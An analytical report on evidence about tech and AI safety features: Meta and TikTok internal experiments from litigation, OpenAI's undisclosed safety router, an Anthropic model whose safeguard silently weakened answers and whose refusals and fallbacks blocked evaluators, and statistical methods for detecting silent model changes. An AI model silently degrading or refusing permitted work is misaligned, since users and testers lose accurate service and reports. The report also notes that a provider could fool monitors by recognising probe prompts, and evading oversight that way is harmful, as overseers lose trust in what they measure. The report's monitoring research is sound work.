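ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports Kentucky's allegation that TikTok had three measures of success for the prompt. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was less screen time. TikTok also allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. In Spotify's terms, public trust was a success metric and time on the app was a guardrail, so the prompt could pass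 without reducing screen time at all.

The North Carolina Department of Justice (2024) alleges in its own complaint that the 60-minute "limit" does not work as TikTok says it does. A TikTok spokesman told NPR that the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". In the statement NPR printed, he did not dispute the two averages.

Neither news report gives a sample size or a margin of error for these averages. Allyn and colleagues describe the figures as use "beforehand" and use with the tool, so it is unclear whether TikTok had a control group. Without one, a school holiday could easily move the average by more than a minute and a half. An average drop of that size could also mean that one teenager in ten cut 15 minutes a day and the rest ignored the prompt. The test is decent evidence against a large average effect on screen time, but it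 did not address sleep or mood.

### Hidden like counts on Instagram

In 2019 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced that the app would test hiding like counts on posts, a project known internally as Daisy. Meta's researchers had found that like counts led people to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

According to Lieff Cabraser's brief, Meta's tests of hiding likes found a statistically significant fall in how often both teenagers and adults compared likes. Advertising revenue fell by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. After tests in early 2020, Meta decided against hiding likes for everyone, a decision the districts say it never disclosed to the public. It released the feature as an optional setting in 2021.

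There is strong evidence that Meta's own well-being staff wanted the default. One called Daisy a rare product change that could help almost everyone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that he was "unconvinced" a full launch would be positive, and according to an internal document, Instagram would need stronger evidence to persuade him. It is hard to say who was right, because the brief gives percentages for the costs but reports only that the benefit was statistically significant. In an experiment on millions of people, even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant.

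There is much clearer evidence that few people used the optional version. Soon after launch, 0.72% of users had turned it on, and between January 2023 and March 2025 only 3.48% of young users did. Suppose hiding likes by default would lower the share of teenagers who often compare likes by 10 percentage points. If 3.48% of teenagers use the optional setting and benefit as much as they would under the default, the share falls by about 0.35 points. The favourable test result is therefore weak evidence of how well the feature Meta released works.

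Meta's settlement with the states would require it to hide like counts for teenagers unless they choose otherwise, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

### Take a Break and the missing experiment

Instagram's Take a Break feature reminds people to stop after a long session. When it launched in 2021, Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. The districts cite an internal adoption rate of 0.45%. Both can be true, because the published figure covers only people who had already chosen the feature. If the two figures apply to the same population, about four in a thousand users turned the reminders on and kept them.

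Other optional tools had similarly small audiences, according to figures in the brief:

| Optional Instagram tool | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| Quiet Mode, which limits notifications | 0.26% of users |
| Take a Break | 0.45% |
| Hidden like counts, soon after launch | 0.72% of users |
| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% of young users |

Meta's staff expected this. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, reports the testimony of George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team. The team had argued for turning Take a Break on by default for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified. By core metrics he meant how long and how often people use Meta's products.

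According to Lieff Cabraser's brief, the team could not test the default because leaders considered it a "one-way door". They worried that Meta would look bad if it gave teenagers a protection and then withdrew it. That worry is understandable, and withholding a crisis prompt from a holdback group raises much the same problem. But without a test, nobody measured the version most likely to help, so there was no result for a whistleblower to leak or a court to demand.

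Mosseri testified that Take a Break was one of many safety features and objected to the focus on its early adoption. Meta has turned it on by default for teenagers since introducing separate teen accounts in 2024. That should have greatly increased the number of teenagers who get the reminder, but it doesn't show how many of them then put the phone down.

### Private accounts for teenagers

Meta also argued internally for years about making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. The evidence the districts cite here is mostly forecasts by Meta's growth team, which do not clearly describe a live experiment.

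One forecast was that the default would lose Meta 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. Another, from August 2020, was that 2.2% fewer teenagers would use the app daily in five years. The estimated benefit was 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommended launching, but the growth team recommended waiting, and Meta delayed the launch.

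The districts multiply 5.4 million by 365 and accuse Meta of facilitating 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". This goes beyond the estimate, which the districts first describe as covering unwanted interactions in general, some of which presumably came from other teenagers. The multiplication also assumes that a single forecast would have held every day for a year.

In March 2021 Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them. It also preselected a private setting, but only for new users under 16. In February 2022 an internal emergency review found that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults. The block did not cover users whose age Meta could not predict, and it let through senders who had stated no age. Any study of the block's effect on harm would therefore have measured a feature that was inactive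 for some of the people it was meant for. Meta did not extend the private default to existing teenage accounts until the end of 2024.

One employee wrote that the 2021 change had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", which are Meta's measures of abuse on its platforms. The districts quote this to suggest that Meta was trying to please regulators, but it also counts against their argument that private accounts would have prevented an enormous amount of unwanted contact. The 2021 version may have been too weak, or the metrics may not have been sensitive enough to detect a benefit, but a single chat message without data can't establish which explanation is right.

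### Project Mercury

Project Mercury tested Facebook itself rather than a safety feature, but it measured something much closer to harm than reminders or message requests. In late 2019 Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen designed a study that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and compare them with people who carried on as normal. The data would come from surveys, Meta's logs and participants' smartphones.

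In Meta's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and internally attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that a staff member insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, questioned whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that not publishing a bad result would make Meta look like a tobacco company.

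Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in LegalReader, said that the researchers had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, that the pilot tested whether the design worked, and that the study stopped because it did not.

The objection is serious because people know when they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because only the group that quits has that expectation. But Meta could have investigated this, for example by checking whether the effect was larger among people who already distrusted Facebook. The brief also quotes a Meta data scientist who, in December 2020, cited an experiment in which a month off Facebook improved self-reported well-being. I think the pilot is modest evidence that a short break makes people feel better, but a poor basis for estimating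 how much.

The districts contrast Mercury with Meta's answer to the US Senate in December 2020. Senators had asked whether the company could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and it answered "No." The districts call this a lie. Mercury alone does not prove that, because the quoted finding is about people in general who stopped using Facebook, and the senators asked about increased use among teenage girls. A 2019 internal report that young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression is closer to the question, although it describes users' beliefs rather than a measured correlation. A candid answer to the senators would have mentioned both the Mercury finding and the 2019 report.

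### What the 2026 trials added

Meta's practices came before courts in Los Angeles, New Mexico and Oakland in 2026. In Los Angeles, Meta and Google were found liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman and owed her $6 million. New Mexico won a judgment of nearly $1 billion in August, according to the privacy group EPIC. The Oakland trial, which four states brought, began on 18 August and stopped about a week later when Meta agreed to settle. The settlement still needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

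OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) quotes an advocate who says the trials put thousands of internal documents into the public record. Witnesses at the trials also explained how decisions were made. Volichenko, for instance, testified that colleagues had told him the well-being team existed mainly to protect Meta in future lawsuits.

Some exhibits concerned evidence that may no longer exist. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, described an internal survey of about 269,000 Instagram users' bad experiences. It alleges that Meta directed staff to destroy key parts of the data, citing messages between two researchers about a question on emotional impact. The allegation is an opponent's interpretation of a chat, so it deserves caution.

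The Oakland case produced no verdict on whether Meta had misled people about its safety features. Months earlier, the judge had declined to rule on particular statements because neither side had identified them (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The settlement may eventually produce better evidence than the trial did. According to Tech Policy Press, it gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data, internal documents and staff.

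### Selection by companies and by their opponents

Companies can mislead with accurate numbers, as with the 90% figure for Take a Break. Meta surveyed 20,000 Facebook users in 2018, and its researchers reported internally that 3.1% had severe "problematic use", such as losing control over their time on the app, and 55% had a mild form. But the company published 3.1% as an upper bound. A larger survey the next year, with revised questions, put problematic use at 12.5%. The districts say Meta never published that result.

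Plaintiffs, by contrast, select the evidence that makes a company look bad. The school districts filed their brief to stop the judge from dismissing their case before trial. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour and may not weigh it, so their lawyers have no reason to mention a safety test that went well. The exhibit numbers run past 1,180. Even if Meta had run 50 well-being experiments and launched 45 of the features, a good lawyer would write about the other five.

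Meta allowed changes to its ranking algorithm to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but only 0.1% for the general population. The districts call this shocking, and Meta's own expert conceded that it could plausibly be less protective of teenagers than it should be. But there may be a less sinister explanation, because a smaller group gives a noisier measurement. Another Meta document in the brief puts teenagers at 18% of daily users, which would make the margin of error for them 1/√0.18, or about 2.4 times, as wide. The two limits also differ by a factor of 2.4. This may be a coincidence, and teenagers would bear the extra risk either way, but it suggests that Meta may have set the limits according to what the tests could detect.

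Litigation evidence is also old by the time the public can read it. Meta halted Mercury in 2020, and the public learned of it in 2025. The districts acknowledge that the discovery deadline kept them from adequately investigating how well Meta thinks its 2024 teen accounts work, which is what a parent would want to know today.

Research that a company avoids or deletes will not show up in court. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta for six years, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025 and then answered senators' questions in writing. In those answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he alleges that Meta's lawyers blocked some studies, had others changed to collect less incriminating data, and edited the results of nearly all his reports after 2021. Meta disputes that its lawyers edit results. It called the whistleblowers' account a "false narrative" and said it had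 approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that the number is irrelevant if the studies avoid measuring harm.

One senator asked about Meta's statement that it had added protections for young people in virtual reality. Sattizahn answered that nobody could verify the statement because the company gave no dates, so outsiders could not compare conditions before and after the change. It also didn't say whether the protections were in place, had been adopted by anyone, or were effective. He added that default settings for teenagers work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers, and that its age data are unreliable. Readers who doubt his other allegations can still confirm that the public statement lacks dates, adoption rates and results.

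### AI companies

Much less evidence is public about AI companies. In the New Mexico trial, the computer scientist Damon McCoy testified that, according to internal documents, Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). His testimony contains no experimental result that we could compare with a public claim.

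Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's live tests still comes from OpenAI. The company therefore chose most of the evidence, although some of it, such as its account of the sycophantic update, was unflattering.

The lawsuits that states filed against OpenAI in 2026 could change this, because the states can obtain A/B test results, adoption figures and records of launch decisions through discovery. But the states that sued Meta in 2023 did not get their case before a jury until August 2026, and a similar pace would put a trial against OpenAI in 2029. By then ChatGPT will probably run on models and safeguards quite different from the ones covered in those records.

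## Can outsiders tell that a safety feature has been switched on?

Court records come out years late, so people who want to know what a chatbot does today have to observe it from outside. ChatGPT users did this in September 2025 and found that OpenAI had begun testing a safety feature on them.

### The safety router of September 2025

ChatGPT had recently gained a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which take longer to work through a request. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would "soon" use the router to send messages showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests. The notice gave no start date or number of users.

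By 27 September users had found signs that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name missing from the notice. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced his post. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress, and wrote that the router switched models temporarily, one message at a time. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout". As with Anthropic's crisis banner, a user who never noticed a switch could not tell whether their account was in the test.

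Users could see very little of this. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify them of a switch, and Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, found no way to turn the routing off. According to Turley, ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But the router chose a model separately for each message, including that question, so the answer may have described a different model from the one that wrote the previous reply. The Decoder also reported that questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness triggered a switch, so asking which model was active could have caused a switch too.

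The most detailed evidence comes from an anonymous paper, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), which examined the data behind 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. One field showed that automatic switching was on, and another named the model that had replied. In one example, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.

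This is a good lead, since Turley confirmed that a router existed and The Decoder reported that other users saw similar results. But the exchanges all came from one user who had given the chatbot a persona, an AI model parsed the data, and the two prompts presumably followed different messages. Lex concluded that any emotional or personal language triggers the router, but 48 exchanges are too few to establish that.

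Neither OpenAI's notice nor Turley's post gave the share of messages that the router diverted, how often it did so by mistake, or what happened to the people who got the more cautious replies. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that even the threshold was unclear. Without a stated target, outsiders can't define an error rate. Diverting a cheerful thank-you, for example, was a false alarm if the router was meant to catch acute distress, but intended behavior if it was meant to catch every emotional message.

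OpenAI had announced the feature in advance, so "secret" is too strong. The change still counts as a silent update under Abraham and Bucknall's test, because no disclosure tied it to a named version and date.

### A safeguard that users could not see

A company can also fully disclose a safeguard but not tell users when it is active. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with its new model, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 visibly handed requests that raised cybersecurity or biology concerns to a weaker model, but for requests about building frontier language models, the safeguards limited how useful its answers were without notifying the user. Willison (2026) quotes the system card as saying that in these cases Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic said it was concerned that recent models could accelerate their own development.

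Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an outsider would need to send about 10,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and would then have to recognise that a single mediocre answer had been deliberately made worse. Someone who tested only requests about training language models would encounter it much sooner, but would first have to suspect that the safeguard targeted that topic. The public learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had documented it.

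Anthropic backed down after researchers objected strongly, Dent (2026) reported on 11 June in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to a company post that Willison quotes.

Even visible fallbacks made the model hard to test. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. It also reports a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. In its launch text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Both figures can be right, since benchmarks concentrate on difficult technical requests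 that most users never make. The 95% figure also could not reveal the hidden safeguard, which by design involved no fallback.

### Reading an app's data and code

Lex found the router in data that ChatGPT did not display on the page. In February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, found rerouting in a similar way. The user reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, that they had selected GPT-5.3-Codex but the log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that answered.

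One anonymous log is weak evidence, but OpenAI's statements support it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* lists automated classifiers among the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes the company's plan to add notices to "make users aware that they are being rerouted", so rerouting had begun before the notices were in place. For later models, OpenAI describes on-screen messages, such as one telling the user that a request needs additional safety checks.

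Labels in an app's data can show exactly which feature acted on which message, far more precisely than any statistical method. But the company can delete or rename the labels at any time, and their accuracy depends on the company.

Outsiders can find a feature in an app's code before any user has it. A crisis prompt in the code shows that the company has built it, but the current value of its feature flag is usually stored on the company's servers, so the code alone usually doesn't show whether the prompt is switched on.

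The social network X has published large parts of the system that ranks its posts, which makes it a good test of how much outsiders can learn from code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced decisions backwards through about 615,000 lines of this code, starting from the timeline that users see. They found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. Most of the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. One setting visible in the code reduces the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Its default is 0.75, but X can override it on the live service.

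The release also contained code that the current system no longer uses. A reader who did not check for this would have counted 36 obsolete references as further dead ends. The same mistake could lead someone to report an abandoned safety feature as active. Bekavac and Mayer point out that even with complete code, outsiders cannot confirm that the published version is the one that runs.

### Comparing accounts

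Someone who suspects a staged rollout can look for differences between accounts. If a company gives a feature to a random 10% of accounts, a tester needs 29 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one has it. At 1%, the tester needs 299.

This works well for something visible, such as a new button, a banner or a label in the data, but badly for a change in how a chatbot talks, because replies vary even between accounts with identical features. The company may also have limited the rollout to one country, age group or subscription. In that case, all 299 accounts could lack the feature while millions of other people have it.

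### Tracking log probabilities

Statistical tests can detect changes that are unlabeled and have no visible effect. They mostly target application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send requests directly to a model. Each address that serves a model is called an endpoint.

The cheapest of these tests uses the probabilities that a model calculates before it writes anything. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible token a probability and then picking one. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The log probability is −0.69 for a probability of 50% and −2.30 for 10%.

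Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. Identical requests give slightly different numbers, because a server processes many users' requests together and may use different chips each time. One odd reading therefore proves nothing, and the test has to compare averages:

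1. Collect *N* responses at one time and *N* more at a later time.
2. For each token *i*, compute its average log probability in the earlier responses, *a*ᵢ, and in the later ones, *b*ᵢ. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Average the absolute differences over all *n* tokens: *S* = (1/*n*) × Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
4. Mix all 2*N* responses together, split them at random into two groups and compute *S* again. Repeat this many times.
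5. Count how often a random split gives an *S* at least as large as the real one. This share is the *p*-value, and a very small one means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Suppose the average for "Hello" goes from −0.70 to −0.82, for "Hi" from −1.40 to −1.25 and for "X" from −2.30 to −2.33. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so *S* is 0.10. If random splits almost never produce an *S* that large, the endpoint has probably changed.

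The letter "x" is unrelated to the change being tested for. The method works because retraining a model usually alters nearly all its internal numbers, so even an irrelevant prompt gets slightly different probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues checked this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some retrained on only one example. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking the model 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer replies.

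The confidence intervals for 0.915 and 0.878 overlap, so the gain over the algebra questions is mainly a lower price. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with the longer replies and $332 with the algebra questions. An earlier public project that tested five models four times a day shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months, though they followed each endpoint for a little under three months on average. At each check, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

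They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. The provider still decides how to run such models, so they may be less stable than users expect. Two of the 37 were probably duplicates, since they appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model.

No provider confirmed any of them. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The strict thresholds make it unlikely that noise explains many of the 37, but they also exclude small changes. An *S* of 1.0 requires the tokens' probabilities to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the shift in the example above would not have counted.

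### Tracking prompts on the border

Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed B3IT, a change-detection method that needs only the model's ordinary output (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

It relies on prompts for which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. These are called border inputs. A setting known as temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of token. If Δ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two tokens and *T* is the temperature, the probability of the leading token is

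*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*T*)).

With a perfect tie, Δ is 0 and each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update moves Δ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, *p* rises from 50% to 99.995%, and the other token practically disappears. For an ordinary prompt with a gap of 1, the leading token appears every time at low temperature, both before and after the update, so the outsider sees no change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change to the model becomes infinitely strong if there is a tie and vanishes if there is none.

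Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. This is probably because computers round numbers and servers add a little noise. To find ties, an outsider sends a thousand or more very short prompts, three times each, at temperature zero, and keeps any that produce more than one output. The outsider then sends each of these border inputs 50 times to record how often each output appears.

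Outsiders monitor the platform by sending five border inputs three times each and comparing the outputs with the record. A single border input would give too many false alarms, because when two outputs are equally likely, the same one appears three times in a row by chance a quarter of the time. This happens for all five inputs at once in only about one in a thousand checks. After a real change, the old border inputs may no longer be on the border, so the search for border inputs has to start again.

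B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only output text reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67.

| | Log-probability tracking | Border-input tracking (B3IT) |
|---|---|---|
| What the endpoint must return | Log probabilities | Ordinary text |
| Where it can work | 23% of 710 endpoints | 73% to 78% of 131 low-cost endpoints |
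| Requests in an hourly schedule | 1 | 15 |
| Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Live trial | 189 endpoints, over four months | 53 endpoints, 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |

The two methods differ in price mainly because they require different numbers of requests, since a single request costs about the same with either. A university or a newspaper could afford to monitor hundreds of endpoints with either method.

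B3IT's live trial checked endpoints once a day and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. One of the eight changes matched a public record, a changelog entry from the provider Together AI saying that on 29 January it redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. This match helps confirm that the method finds real changes. The other seven remain unconfirmed, although a similar changelog entry may explain two of them.

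Another kind of test checks whether two endpoints serve the same model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for people who buy model access through resellers, since a reseller may charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheap one. The test repeatedly prompts both endpoints to choose from a short list, such as a few numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents. But the customer needs a second endpoint known to serve the right model, and no independent one exists when the endpoint being tested is OpenAI's own chatbot.

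### Why a chatbot app is harder to monitor

OpenAI's results in the log-probability study show how little an API can reveal about an app. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints, although OpenAI started testing the safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025, during their monitoring period. They did not detect the router because it operated in the app, while the endpoints served models directly.

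A feature that acts on signs of distress does nothing to a neutral message, so an outsider has to send messages that should trigger it. Prompts chosen for their sensitivity to retraining won't reveal it. A monitor that sent only the letter "x" would have missed the router, even from inside the app.

Apps also use information that a test lacks. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses when it detects a possible serious risk. An API request or a new account has no such history. A tester who sends one worrying message from a new account could therefore get an ordinary reply when a user who has sent worrying messages for a week would get a much more careful one.

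Partial changes are difficult to detect too. Miao and colleagues describe an endpoint that sends a share π of requests to another model as a mixture:

*P* = (1 − π) × *P*₀ + π × *P*₁,

where *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the two models' probabilities of giving a particular answer. If the usual model picks the number 7 in 40% of cases, the other picks it in 10%, and 1% of requests go to the other model at random, the overall share falls from 40% to 39.7%. Detecting that reliably would take about 418,000 requests before the change and as many after it. In a staged rollout that assigns whole accounts, the problem takes a different form, because a given account gets either the old version every time or the new one every time. An outsider with one account could then send a million requests and learn nothing about the other group.

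These tests are most useful for showing when to investigate, because an alarm does not identify the cause. A new safety classifier, a compressed version of the model that is cheaper to run, and a different type of chip can all change the outputs. Chauvin and colleagues found one case where the text of the tokens had changed but the probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial update to the software that converts between tokens and text. Miao and colleagues warn that their test cannot distinguish a substituted model from other changes in how a provider serves the model.

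A company could also evade monitoring by recognising the prompts and returning the old answers, although Chauvin and colleagues think that being discovered would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Ordinary business decisions can interfere with monitoring too. On 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output. This made one-token monitoring impossible through OpenRouter, though it still worked through OpenAI's own API.

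### From the safety test to the served model

Even if an outsider finds out which model answered a message, the published safety results are relevant only if the company tested that same model with the same safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall call a checkable link between the results and the model that answered a chain of custody, and they looked for one at nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about public documents and ordinary API access. On average, the providers earned 44% of the available points.

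| What the provider does | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it tested, in a form that API users can request | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match a served response to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its usage policy to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses the exact version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row covers seven providers because the other two had no comparable chatbot.

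OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it does not specify which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. API users therefore cannot tell from the card whether the scores apply to the version they are using. ChatGPT users have even less information, because the app does not show a dated version.

Anthropic came closest, stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released version, which API users can request by name. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Users also have to trust that the name in an API response belongs to the model Anthropic tested, just as they have to trust the labels that revealed OpenAI's rerouting. An honest company's labels are good evidence,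 but outsiders can't check whether they are correct.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who serves it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. A safety test on one of these services is therefore poor evidence about the other.

Replicate, a company that hosts models, has a better way to identify versions. It labels each one with a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. It also keeps old versions available. Users must still trust Replicate to run the version they request, but if it attached an old code to new files, it would be making a false statement that an auditor could check. A hash of the model alone would not cover a router or a crisis classifier that runs separately, so a chatbot company would need to identify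 those too.

One person scored all nine providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have disagreed. The paper also contains at least one slip, giving the number of providers that document changes in a model's behaviour as four in the text and three in the accompanying code. Small differences in score, such as OpenAI's 23 points against Cohere's 22, therefore mean little.

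The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched documents, archived pages and technical references for a counterexample before accepting one. They caution that a zero reflects a lack of public evidence and does not show that a company has misled anyone. OpenAI may well have excellent internal records of which version it tested and when it released it.

### Contracts that restrict testing

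An outsider with the right method may still lack permission to use it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere earned the highest percentage score on the same scorecard, but its terms explicitly prohibit use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes".

The other five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. Their terms restrict using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses as restrictions because a company could apply them to benchmarking. That reading is broad, since a psychologist who checks whether a chatbot offers a helpline is hardly developing a competing product, and a court might well agree. But few researchers can risk a legal dispute, and a company can stop a test without suing by cutting off access.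 In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI was a direct competitor and still had its own models to work on, but an academic who lost access partway through a study would be unable to finish it.

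## Can outside testers measure whether a safety feature works?

Outsiders who know that a safety feature is active still have to find out what it does. One way is to use test accounts, which researchers register under a fictional identity to see how a product treats a certain kind of user. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for safer technology for children, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, mostly from accounts for fictional teenagers.

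ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts before OpenAI launched the new mode on 18 August 2026. The Institute repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts between 25 August and 28 September. OpenAI was releasing the features gradually, so the testers first confirmed that their accounts had the new mode.

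The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the testing does not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but keeps full editorial control. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) names OpenAI as one of Common Sense Media's funders. The harsh rating suggests that this funding did not make the Institute lenient. But because Common Sense Media is also an advocacy group, its test counts deserve more weight than its overall risk rating.

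### Crisis advice before and after the launch

Before the test, three psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers sent these prompts from accounts of 13-year-olds linked to a parent's account and recorded what each reply recommended.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
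| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −19 to −1 |
| Referred to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% | −19 to −1 |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −19 to +1 |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% | −11 to +5 |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +1 to +13 |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% | −17 to −3 |

Common Sense Media's best-known claim is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. After the launch, 74% of replies gave a hotline, professional or medical resource, and the claim refers to the other 26%. That share was 23% before the launch, so the miss rate was high both times and did not clearly rise. Counting only hotlines gives a much higher miss rate, 77% after the launch.

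The share of replies that included each kind of resource fell by about 10 percentage points, but the share with none rose by only three points. ChatGPT had mostly started giving teenagers fewer options per reply, and had seldom stopped offering any. The Institute also found that replies had become about half as long, which fits this pattern.

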